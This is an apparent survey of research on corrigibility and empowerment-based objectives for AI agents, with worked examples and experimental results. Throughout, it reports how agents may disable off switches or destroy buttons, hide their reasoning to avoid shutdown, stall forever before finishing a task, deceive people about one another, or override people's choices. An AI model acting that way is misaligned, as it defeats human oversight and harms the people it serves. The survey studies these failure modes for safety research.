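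Other repairs try to make an agent accept correction without relying on uncertainty. Armstrong proposes compensating it for each change of goal. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, the new one becomes

v − E[v if the change happens] + E[u if it doesn't]

If a robot expects a reward of 10 from making coffee and would expect 4 from washing cups, it gets a bonus of 6 when its goal is changed to washing cups. It then has nothing to gain by preventing or causing the change. But it also has no reason to maintain the system for changing its goal, and might take that system apart for materials. Carey shows that a simple version of this method can fail if the robot gains even a trivial reward by avoiding the shutdown button.

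Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can justify disobeying them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly ranks several safety objectives above the task, including keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and proves that an agent with this ranking accepts correction in a one-step model. Taken literally, such a ranking would make a robot abandon its task to reduce the risk of a broken switch by one in a billion. The paper also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a robot that always obeys the switch can still do more harm than good.

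*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) first gives the agent a way to refuse any change to its goal without losing reward. The agent then has no reason to give up reward to prevent changes another way, such as by taking a detour to disable the off switch. Next, the agent receives a new reward for each action, equal to what it predicts the action would achieve if it refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses changes, and a detour to disable the switch is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting changes earns 10.1, the highest reward available. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it doesn't protect its goal for the sake of later rewards.

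The method worked in simulated grid worlds. A version that used only prompts also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. The method requires that disabling the system for changing goals always leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Because the method applies to nearly any goal, designers could in principle use it with empowerment as the goal, provided the measure of control ignores which goal the agent has. The agent would then let people give it a task, but it would still have no reason to find out what they wanted before they told it.

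## Combining control with a goal already known

An agent that accepts a new goal may still be badly placed to pursue it. If the office robot finishes its first order far from everything else, the second order will take longer. An agent that considers only its present goal ignores this delay, while one that values only control has no reason to finish its present task. Several researchers have tried combining the two aims, so that the agent pursues its present goal but keeps some options open for the next one.

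### Empowerment with a minimum standard

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep the definition of empowerment but restrict which behaviour counts. Goal-directed empowerment considers only distributions over action sequences whose expected reward reaches a chosen minimum Q̄:

max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄

Q(s, A) is the total reward the agent would get by carrying out the sequence A and then following the best policy for its present goal. Instead of choosing a minimum for every state, the designer can choose one number μ and maximise

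I(A; S′ | s) + μ E[Q(s, A)]

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm also solves this combined problem if μQ(s,a) is added to d(a) in the exponent. With μ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and with a very large μ almost all the probability goes to the best actions for the present goal.

Suppose the office robot is in the corridor, its job is in the kitchen, every step carries a penalty of 1, and the storeroom door no longer sticks. Going straight into the kitchen gives a total penalty of 1. Staying put for a step first gives a total of 2, and visiting either of the other rooms first gives a total of 3.

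| μ | Probability of entering the kitchen | Goal-directed empowerment | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 bits | −2.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.75 bits | −1.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.70 bits | −1.16 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 bits | −1 |

These probabilities only measure the robot's options. An agent that moved towards states with higher goal-directed empowerment would reach places with many good options, but not necessarily its goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore define a separate policy that looks one step ahead and picks the action whose next state has the best combination of information and μ-weighted reward.

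### The trade-off curve

The first experiment used a 9 by 9 grid with walls. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the goal, and one move in five slipped sideways. With μ = 0, the agent behaved like an ordinary empowerment maximiser. With μ = 0.25, it always reached the goal but passed through cells with high empowerment where it could. With μ = 128, it followed the optimal policy.

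Averaged over all cells, two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits and regret was 1.78 when μ = 0. Both fell to zero as μ grew. At intermediate values of μ, the agent kept some empowerment with little regret, because in many cells two moves approached the goal almost equally well. In a larger maze, goal-directed empowerment was lower along the straight routes to the goal and lowest near their ends, where fewer alternatives remained.

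The curve understates the regret that comes from seeking control. It shows the regret of the distribution used to measure options, calculated as if the agent followed the best policy after two steps. The agent actually follows neither that distribution nor that policy. An empowerment maximiser that settles in a cell away from the goal loses another point at every step, so its true regret grows without limit.

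### An agent that stops at a tunnel

In a second experiment, on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel, and the ways round it were much longer. With a horizon of four steps and μ = 0.03, an agent that came to the tunnel stopped at the entrance. With μ = 0.04, it went one cell in and stopped there. It went through and reached the goal only with a larger value, such as 0.17.

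Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that the halted agent is like one that is not fully committed to its goal and has taken a position that could also serve a new one. Waiting there would be sensible if a new goal were likely to arrive soon, but the agent has no estimate of when its goal might change, and it will stand at the entrance forever if the goal never changes.

The agent keeps waiting because its policy scores each pause as a short delay. Moving one cell closer to the goal saves about one step, which is worth 0.03 bits when μ = 0.03. If entering the tunnel reduces empowerment by more than that, the agent prefers to wait. Q is calculated as if the agent will soon set off by the best route, but at the next step the agent makes the same calculation and waits again. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried to make the values match the agent's actual behaviour by recalculating each from the other,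 but the calculation oscillated instead of converging.

A third experiment had two goals. The route to the first crossed cells with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, and the route to the second crossed cells where the agent often slipped. With μ = 10.2, the agent chose the slippery route, as an optimal agent would. With μ = 6.7, it accepted the higher penalty to stay in control. Both agents went up the middle of the grid until they had to choose.

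The delay had no option value here, because the agent knew everything from the start and could pick either goal. The optimal agent also delayed its choice, so the experiment doesn't show any benefit from delaying.

### When the goal moves

The most direct test of readiness used an 18 by 18 grid, again with a tunnel on the shortest route. One agent followed the optimal policy for its current goal and went into the tunnel. The other used goal-directed empowerment, with μ = 0.03 and a horizon of three steps, and took a longer route through open space. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell, and each agent applied its own method to the new goal. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent using empowerment did no worse than the other and perhaps slightly better.

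This is weak support because the researchers counted rewards only from the moment the goal moved, so the empowered agent's longer first route didn't lower its score. The goal also moved in every trial, so the test can't show whether the detour is worth taking when the goal might stay put. Suppose the detour adds four steps if the goal stays put, but saves three overall if the goal moves, because the agent is in the open. Then the detour saves steps on average only if the goal has more than a 57% chance of moving before the agent arrives. On the other hand, the empowered agent kept choosing empowered routes after the goal moved, which may have lengthened its second trip and hidden some of the benefit of its position.

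The test also omits the most relevant comparison, an agent with a prior over goals. The optimal agent plans as though its goal will never move, so it does not prepare for a change. An agent with a goal prior would account for the chance that the goal moves and for where it might go, and would take the detour only when that reduced its total expected cost.

### Adding empowerment to the reward

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, avoid the inconsistency that halted the agent at the tunnel. They put control into the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow:

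V(s) = max over π and q of the average of {αR(s,a) + β log [q(a|s′,s) / π(a|s)] + γV(s′)}

As in Mohamed and Rezende's method, q predicts the action from the states before and after it. The average of the logarithm therefore estimates mutual information, here under the agent's own policy. The weights α and β set the importance of reward and control. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated calculation converges to it, so the values describe what the agent will do.

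Consistent values don't guarantee that the agent finishes its task. One variant of the method gives the agent a bonus for being in states where it has a lot of control. Suppose the bonus is 2 bits per step in a corridor, and finishing the task earns 10 but ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, staying in the corridor forever is worth 40 bits, so the agent finishes only if the bonus's weight β is less than a quarter of the task reward's weight α. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 200 bits and β must be less than a twentieth of α. If β is too large, this agent knowingly chooses never to finish, whereas the one at the tunnel keeps putting it off.

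Leibfried and colleagues mainly wanted faster learning. In simulated robot tasks, adding empowerment often improved performance early in training, including for a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The method didn't consistently beat SAC, a strong standard algorithm. They explain that reward and empowerment can conflict, because some tasks give high rewards in states with little empowerment. They chose α = 10 and β = 0.1 after initial experiments on two of the tasks. For future work, they suggest changing the balance between reward and empowerment during training and testing the method on several tasks in a row.

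Rewarding an agent for control over the part of the world relevant to its goal may help more than rewarding control in general. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi trained an agent to move a can to a waste bin, with a picking tool lying nearby. The agent took about 37,400 episodes to learn the best solution with no bonus, 31,000 with a bonus for control over everything, and 28,800 with a bonus for control over the can alone. The researchers suspect that the general bonus made it harder to deliver the can because the bin was in a cell with low empowerment.

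This bonus is more like a goal prior than it appears, because someone had to decide that the can mattered. The experiment also measured only how quickly the agent learned one task and did not test how ready it was for another.

### Penalties for losing future tasks

The future-task bonus of Krakovna and colleagues, described earlier, also rewards an agent for keeping options open while it pursues a known goal, but it doesn't measure those options in bits.

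This difference matters when an agent replaces one option with another. In one of their simulated worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt. If an agent broke a vase but gained access to the sushi, it might be able to reach as many states as before, so a penalty for lost empowerment could be zero. The future-task bonus would still fall, because the comparison with a default policy gives the agent no credit for gaining the sushi.

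The timing of the comparison matters too. Suppose an agent opens a door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the default is recalculated at every step, then once the door is open, the default includes a broken vase, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the beginning.

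They tested the bonus in four worlds where the quickest way to finish the task did needless damage. In the last three, the agent could not finish without doing something irreversible.

| Average number of side effects | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task bonus, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to calculate |
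| Future-task bonus, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A bonus for being able to return to the start fails in the last three worlds because the agent is bound to lose it, and further damage then carries no extra penalty. The future-task bonus still falls more if the agent sets fire to the kitchen than if it breaks an egg for an omelette.

To set the weight β on future tasks, the researchers tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one that still let the agent complete its present task. For the neural network, they accepted 90% of the full reward. This rule prevents the failure at the tunnel, provided the designer can test the agent beforehand. But it weights future tasks as heavily as the present task allows, whether or not anyone is likely to ask for them.

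### What a bit is worth

Every method that adds bits to reward needs an exchange rate between the two, and the definition of empowerment doesn't provide one. The rate also depends on the units of reward. If every step in the tunnel experiment had a reward of −10 instead of −1, the best route to the goal would be the same, but an agent with μ = 0.03 would behave roughly as it did with μ = 0.3 and go through the tunnel.

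Fixing the units doesn't help much, because bits differ in value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent will get a new goal, which is equally likely to be any of 16 end states and is worth 10. Going from one reachable end state to two adds 1 bit and raises the expected reward by 0.31. Going from eight to 16 also adds 1 bit but raises the expected reward by 2.5, so no single exchange rate between bits and reward is right for both cases.

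A constant rate is correct under the Gumbel prior described earlier, where each doubling of the options adds the same amount of expected reward. If the prior's scale is b and a new goal arrives with probability q, each bit is worth about 0.69bq. Someone who picks a constant rate is therefore implicitly guessing how valuable and how likely new goals are.

Some of the rates look strange when read this way. With μ = 0.03, one bit is worth about 33 steps, but crossing the 12 by 12 grid from corner to corner takes only 22 if nothing is in the way. If only the goal cell can change, it is hard to see how one bit of control over the next four steps could save an agent more steps than crossing the whole grid takes.

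With a goal prior, the rate follows from the chance that the goal will change. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that learns its true goal with probability p at each step, whatever it does. They prove that until then its best policy is to maximise, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, the total of

(1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s, R)]

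The first expectation is the average reward in the present state and the second is its average optimal value. Both are in units of reward, so the agent doesn't need a rate for converting bits into reward. Suppose moving to a certain state would lower the average reward by 0.2 per step but raise the average optimal value by 10. Being there is still better if p is above about 2%. Turner and colleagues note that the future-task bonus is approximately a special case, with a uniform prior over goal states.

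The same reasoning applies when the agent knows its current goal but that goal may change. The current goal's reward then replaces the average reward, and the prior describes the next goal. Such an agent might also stop at a tunnel, but only if the goal is likely enough to move soon. Suppose the goal is five steps away through a tunnel, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 per time step until it arrives. If the goal moves before then, it moves only once, to a place outside the tunnel ten steps from the entrance. With a 5% chance of a move at each step, the average total penalty is 6.8 for going in and 30 for waiting at the entrance until the goal moves. Waiting is better only if the chance is above about 39% per step.

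Turner and colleagues tested an existing method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue 20 randomly generated goals. The agent learned its true goal after ten steps, and its score counted rewards for that goal from before and after that point. In a world where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalised agent beat one without the penalty for 78% of 1,000 random goals. In a world where it could bump into a pedestrian, it beat the other agent for only 49% of goals, though its average score was slightly higher. This test is fairer than the one with the moving goal because the early steps counted. But the penalty's weight was again set by hand, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic goal prior is hard to specify.

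For robots that receive one task after another, Dhakal and colleagues make the trade-off entirely in costs. Their planner chooses the final state s′ with the lowest value of

(cost of reaching s′) + Σ P(τ) V(τ, s′)

and considers only states in which the present task is complete. It can therefore take a longer route for the sake of the next task, but it can't stop halfway. In their simulated world of blocks, a robot that had to clear a space put the unwanted block somewhere harmless, at a small extra cost, instead of in a space that the next task would need. Even without time to prepare beforehand, planning this way reduced the average cost per task from 827.8 to 785.1. The cost also fell over each sequence of ten tasks, as the robot gradually put its surroundings in order.

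## Helping people whose goals are unknown

A robot that prepares its surroundings for its next task is also working for whoever will set that task. If it doesn't know what this person wants, it could try to increase the person's control instead of its own. It would apply the same measure to the person's actions and try to give those actions more influence over what happens.

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that robots must protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. An injured person can do less than a healthy one, and someone whose robot responds to orders can do more than someone whose robot ignores them or has broken down. Empowerment alone might therefore cover much of what the three rules require, without the robot having to understand words like "harm".

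Cannell's argument for empowering people goes further, implying that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values. Cannell adds that selfish and altruistic AIs would differ mainly in whose control they maximise. Both would begin by gathering power for themselves, and Cannell accepts that this would make them hard to tell apart from their early behaviour.

### Opening doors and blocking tunnels

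*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a helper trained to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. Calculating the leader's empowerment would have required a list of the leader's actions and a simulator of the world, so the helper used three simpler measures that it could estimate by watching the leader: the number of states the leader can reach within a few steps, the entropy of the leader's state after those steps, and the entropy of its next action. If actions always have the same result, the second measure equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its resulting state under the leader's own policy. In a noisy world it is higher than the mutual information, because it also counts outcomes the leader doesn't control.

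In one grid world, a door separated the leader from an apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there without knowing that the leader wanted the apple. In another, where the reward lay at the end of a tunnel, a helper with a short horizon blocked the leader's path because entering the tunnel would have reduced the leader's choices over the next few steps. A helper with a long enough horizon got out of the way. In a game of tag, helpers that protected the leader's choices did better than helpers trained directly on the leader's success. One likely reason is that the amount of choice changes at every step, which gives the helper more frequent feedback.

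A longer horizon solves the tunnel problem because the leader can come out again, but it wouldn't help a leader whose goal was to settle somewhere for good.

### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method for larger worlds. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible distribution over actions:

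E = average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. Because the formula adds up information over time, the assistant has a reason to create situations where the person's actions will matter later.

To estimate the information, neural networks learn how likely each future is with and without knowledge of the person's latest action. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If putting an onion in a pot makes a finished soup four times as likely, and the soup does get finished, the reward is 2 bits.

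Myers and colleagues also prove a link to the person's average reward J:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain minimum of average reward. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The person's reward function is equally likely to be any division of a fixed total among the states, apart from a constant.
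2. With enough time, the person can reach any state.
3. The person is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they choose an action with probability proportional to e raised to β times its value.
4. The discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

The first assumption is a goal prior that contains no knowledge of what people want. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* likewise connects effective empowerment with expected reward by assuming that rewards are uniformly distributed. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with irreversible accidents, which are among the cases where an assistant's choices matter most. The result is also only a lower bound, so an assistant that guarantees a higher minimum reward could still deliver a lower average reward than another assistant.

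Calculating empowerment from the person's actual behaviour causes a further problem. If someone always makes coffee at nine, their action at nine carries no information, so their effective empowerment is then 0 bits, however many other things they could have done. An assistant that maximises this measure has some reason to lead people away from situations where they know exactly what they want.

Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where a program trained to imitate human players took the person's role. They compared their method with an assistant that inferred the person's reward function, one that acted at random, and AvE, an earlier method that estimates empowerment from how widely the final states vary after random actions.

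| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method earned the most reward in every kitchen. But the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, doing about as well as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third. These results show that one way of inferring goals failed, but they provide little evidence about better ones. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowering assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. Its objective rewards following the person's lead in this way, even if finishing the other soup would have been quicker.

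The method also requires observing the person's actions and learning by trial and error alongside them, which could be difficult outside a simulation.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers who use AI often accept a long suggestion and then spend time repairing the part that rests on a wrong guess. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to write only the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer. Their method, Empower, takes existing code, picks a point in it, and uses a language model to find the longest continuation that satisfies

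−log₂ p(continuation | code so far) < η

The assistant then learns to produce that continuation and stop. With η = 0.32, a continuation qualifies if the model gives it a probability above 80%.

Predictability is linked to empowerment because the mutual information between what a person writes next and the later program can't exceed the entropy of what they write next. Predictable text has low entropy, so the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text may also have little influence. A programmer's name for a temporary variable is hard to guess and usually doesn't affect what the program does, but Empower may still stop and let the programmer choose it.

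Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. The programmer succeeded more than twice as often with one Empower-trained assistant as with the strongest alternative. The training data were solutions by the model that played the programmer, which may have helped, but Empower also raised the success rate when a different model played the programmer.

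Eighteen people then worked with two assistants without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the Empower assistant. It made fewer suggestions per person than the other assistant (about 208, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). They also deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

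People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less. The study is weaker evidence that empowerment was the reason, because the other assistant was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. The study also used an η of 4, raised after a pilot study, which lets through continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16, so the suggested text could be fairly unpredictable.

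### When someone else pays

An assistant that helps one person may reduce another person's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure below comes from 100 random layouts.

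| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered by an empowering assistant | Bystander disempowered by a goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this because the researchers assumed that the bystander moves at random when they calculated the user's future. Its better record therefore seems to come from this modelling choice. Neither objective gave the bystander any weight, and in one layout the empowering assistant moved onto the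 bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

The comparison with random behaviour makes some of these results look worse than they are. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant did not move it. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, though someone still has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where helping the user alone had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

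### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a way to make that decision. They also replace channel capacity because it has no clear meaning in terms of goals, assumes that people can use all their options perfectly, and doesn't cover more than one person.

The second reason is the problem that the Rubik's cube illustrated. If a person has 1,024 actions that each lead to a different outcome, but doesn't know which action leads where, their empowerment is 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power gives this person −10 bits with the usual ζ = 2.

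Their robot forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It has a list of possible goals, each defined as a set of states that would satisfy it, and a model of how people would act if they had each goal. It first calculates the probability C that a person will attain a given goal, discounted for delay. It then combines these probabilities in three steps:

- individual power: I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over goals
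- everyone's present power: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people
- long-term power: L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ], summed over time

The robot is more likely to choose actions that lead to higher L, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest value. Heitzig and Potham added this restraint because L may leave out something important about power, and an agent that fully maximised L might exploit that omission.

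Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from explicit requirements. For individual power, all goals count alike, goals out of reach count for nothing, and an equal delay to every goal doesn't change the ranking. Power in two unrelated situations adds up, and a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. These requirements, together with some technical ones, leave only ζ to choose. The formula for C is less well supported, because the requirements also allow other formulas, and Heitzig and Potham picked the simplest. For long-term power, the requirements allow three forms, and they chose the one that penalises uneven power over time and uncertainty.

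The formula for P strongly favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a present power of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, present power falls to 0.68. If both have 1 bit and one loses it, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. With ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit each and one loses it, even unlimited gains for the other three can't make up for the loss.

But P also falls whenever someone joins the population, because each person adds a positive term to the sum. One person with 2 bits has a present power of 2, while two such people have a present power of 1. A robot that maximised L could therefore have a reason to prevent births. Deaths would also raise P unless the dead remained in the sum with 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids this problem because its set of people is fixed, but they expect difficulties with population ethics in larger settings.

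### Behaviour that follows from the measure

Heitzig and Potham prove results about four kinds of behaviour, each in a very simple model.

The first concerns how many options to offer. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person chooses from a menu of k items, valuing the one they want at 1 and the others at 0. They pick it with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). The results for β = 3 and ζ = 2 are below.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right item | Individual power | Channel capacity |
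|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding items, while Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at about 19. This is an improvement, but the person still picks the wrong item almost half the time. More skilled people would choose no more accurately, because the formula makes their menus longer. With ζ = 4, the best menu has about six items and the person chooses correctly 80% of the time, so the robot's helpfulness depends heavily on ζ.

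The robot will also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay, C is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once. C rises to 0.964 if the robot asks once and falls to 0.958 if it asks twice. This result assumes the robot's objective is only the person's present power.

Third, the robot will make binding commitments about how it will respond to people, because they can plan better when they know what it will do. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), built in this incentive by modelling people as expecting the worst action that the robot hadn't ruled out. The 2026 proof requires only that a perfectly rational person considers every remaining action possible, though it also assumes that the robot can commit to a complete policy.

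The last result concerns two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because if it were destroyed it could never help the person again. It usually leaves the pause button working. In one calculation, where the person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot allows pausing only if it expects the person to press the button on fewer than about one in eleven steps.

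In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it learns about the goal from the person's decision. Here the robot learns nothing about the goal when the person presses the button, and it values the button only as one more option for the person. Someone with good reason to pause the robot often is therefore likely to find that the button no longer works. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted, which should at least discourage it from making people dependent on it.

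Heitzig and Potham predict other behaviours without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms, usually divide resources equally, and withhold dangerous tools from people who would probably hurt themselves. They also predict that it might gain more power than it gives, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

### Inferring the goal instead

The main rival to empowering people is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two co-authors introduced in 2016. The person and the assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it. In the version described in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the assistant starts with a prior b over possible goals θ and updates it after each action a that the person takes:

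b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(a | s, θ)

where π is the person's policy. The aim is to find a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises expected discounted reward. What an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy. Placing a block on the left, for example, says something about the planned shape only if people with a different plan would have placed it elsewhere.

Suppose the office robot has time to unlock one door before a worker arrives, either to the kitchen or to a wing with eight offices. An assistant that maximises the worker's empowerment unlocks the wing, which gives the worker 3 bits of empowerment instead of 0. An assistant that infers goals might start by treating the kitchen and the wing as equally likely destinations. It then sees the worker pick up an empty coffee pot. It assumes that 90% of people going to the kitchen do this and 10% of people going to the wing do,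 so it raises the probability of the kitchen to 0.9 and unlocks the kitchen. If people going to the wing actually pick up coffee pots just as often, the probability should have stayed at 0.5. The empowerment maximiser avoids this mistake because it doesn't infer goals, but it also unlocks the wing when the coffee pot is good evidence that the worker is going to the kitchen.

Heitzig and Potham point out that people's goals change and that their behaviour may not be enough to identify those goals. These are serious difficulties for assistance games. However, Heitzig and Potham's own measure needs a model of how people would act with each possible goal, and the assistant in an assistance game needs the same model to interpret behaviour. Designers who have such a model need only add a prior to start inferring goals.

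A large number of possible goals is no longer an obstacle in itself. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied assistance games to building in Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible target structures. The assistant worked with a model trained to imitate human players, on structures the assistant had not seen in training. It built about 27% of the target structure, and the pair completed about 80%. Some useful work, such as digging a foundation, required very little knowledge of the goal. An assistant that is uncertain about the goal will therefore sometimes do the same broadly useful things as one that maximises empowerment, and can give more specific help as it learns more about the goal.

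Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment standing in for the person's unknown reward. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the sum over goals gives more weight to the likelier ones:

log₂ Σ b(g) C(g)^ζ

If b never changes and all goals are equally likely, the formula ranks states the same way individual power does. With ζ = 1, it instead ranks states by the discounted probability that the person will attain their actual goal, and updating b makes the assistant behave more like one in an assistance game. Another proposal is to let an assistant pursue its user's goal only in ways that don't reduce everyone's long-term power. This seems especially useful for protecting bystanders, because the assistant only has to infer the goal of the user, about whom it has evidence.

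### People who want fewer options

People often give up options for safety. They put fences at the top of stairs, buy electrical sockets that hide live wires, and support limits on weapons. A defender of empowerment can argue that death and injury remove far more options than a fence does. A toddler may not understand the fence, but an assistant that predicts a fall will calculate that the fence leaves the child with more control in the long run.

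This reply works if the assistant calculates control from its own predictions, including predictions of people's mistakes. The assistant then has to decide when to treat an adult like the toddler. Someone who takes up mountaineering also risks dying, and so losing every option, and an assistant that cared only about long-term control might hide their boots to stop them climbing. An assistant that inferred goals could recognise that the person wants to climb, but it would also have to judge how much of their behaviour is a mistake.

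Other choices reduce people's options without being mistakes. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. They don't want assistants to stop people from having children, but their objective doesn't prevent this. Cannell accepts that an AI might try to end reproduction if it served only a narrowly defined group, and argues that human values other than empowerment are the most likely to change over the long run. This is a reason not to fix today's values permanently, but it doesn't justify an assistant overriding what the parents want now.

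The objection also applies to smaller decisions. An autopilot that maximised its pilot's control might keep the aircraft hovering and prevent the pilot from landing, because the pilot can reach more places from the air than from the runway.

### Changing what people want or believe

An assistant in a badly designed assistance game may steer people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. An empowering assistant has less reason to do this because its score doesn't depend on which goal a person has, but it can still raise its score by changing how people think. Cannell expects that human minds could eventually become the main limit on human empowerment, at which point the AI would try to alter them. Cannell thinks these changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, again because of instrumental convergence. But a person who became less interested in friends and games might have more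 control over the future and fewer things they wanted to do with that control.

An assistant that measured control as people perceive it could raise its score by telling someone that a broken lever opens a door. Heitzig and Potham's robot calculates what people can really attain, so this lie would not raise its score. But they predict that it might deceive people about one another when the truth would leave them worse off. Suppose two neighbours will each help repair a shared bridge only if they expect the other to help, and neither expects it. The robot could falsely tell each of them that the other has already agreed. Both would then help repair the bridge, which would increase their power.

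Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts. This would discourage the lie about the bridge, but the size of the penalty would determine how much extra power would justify a lie.
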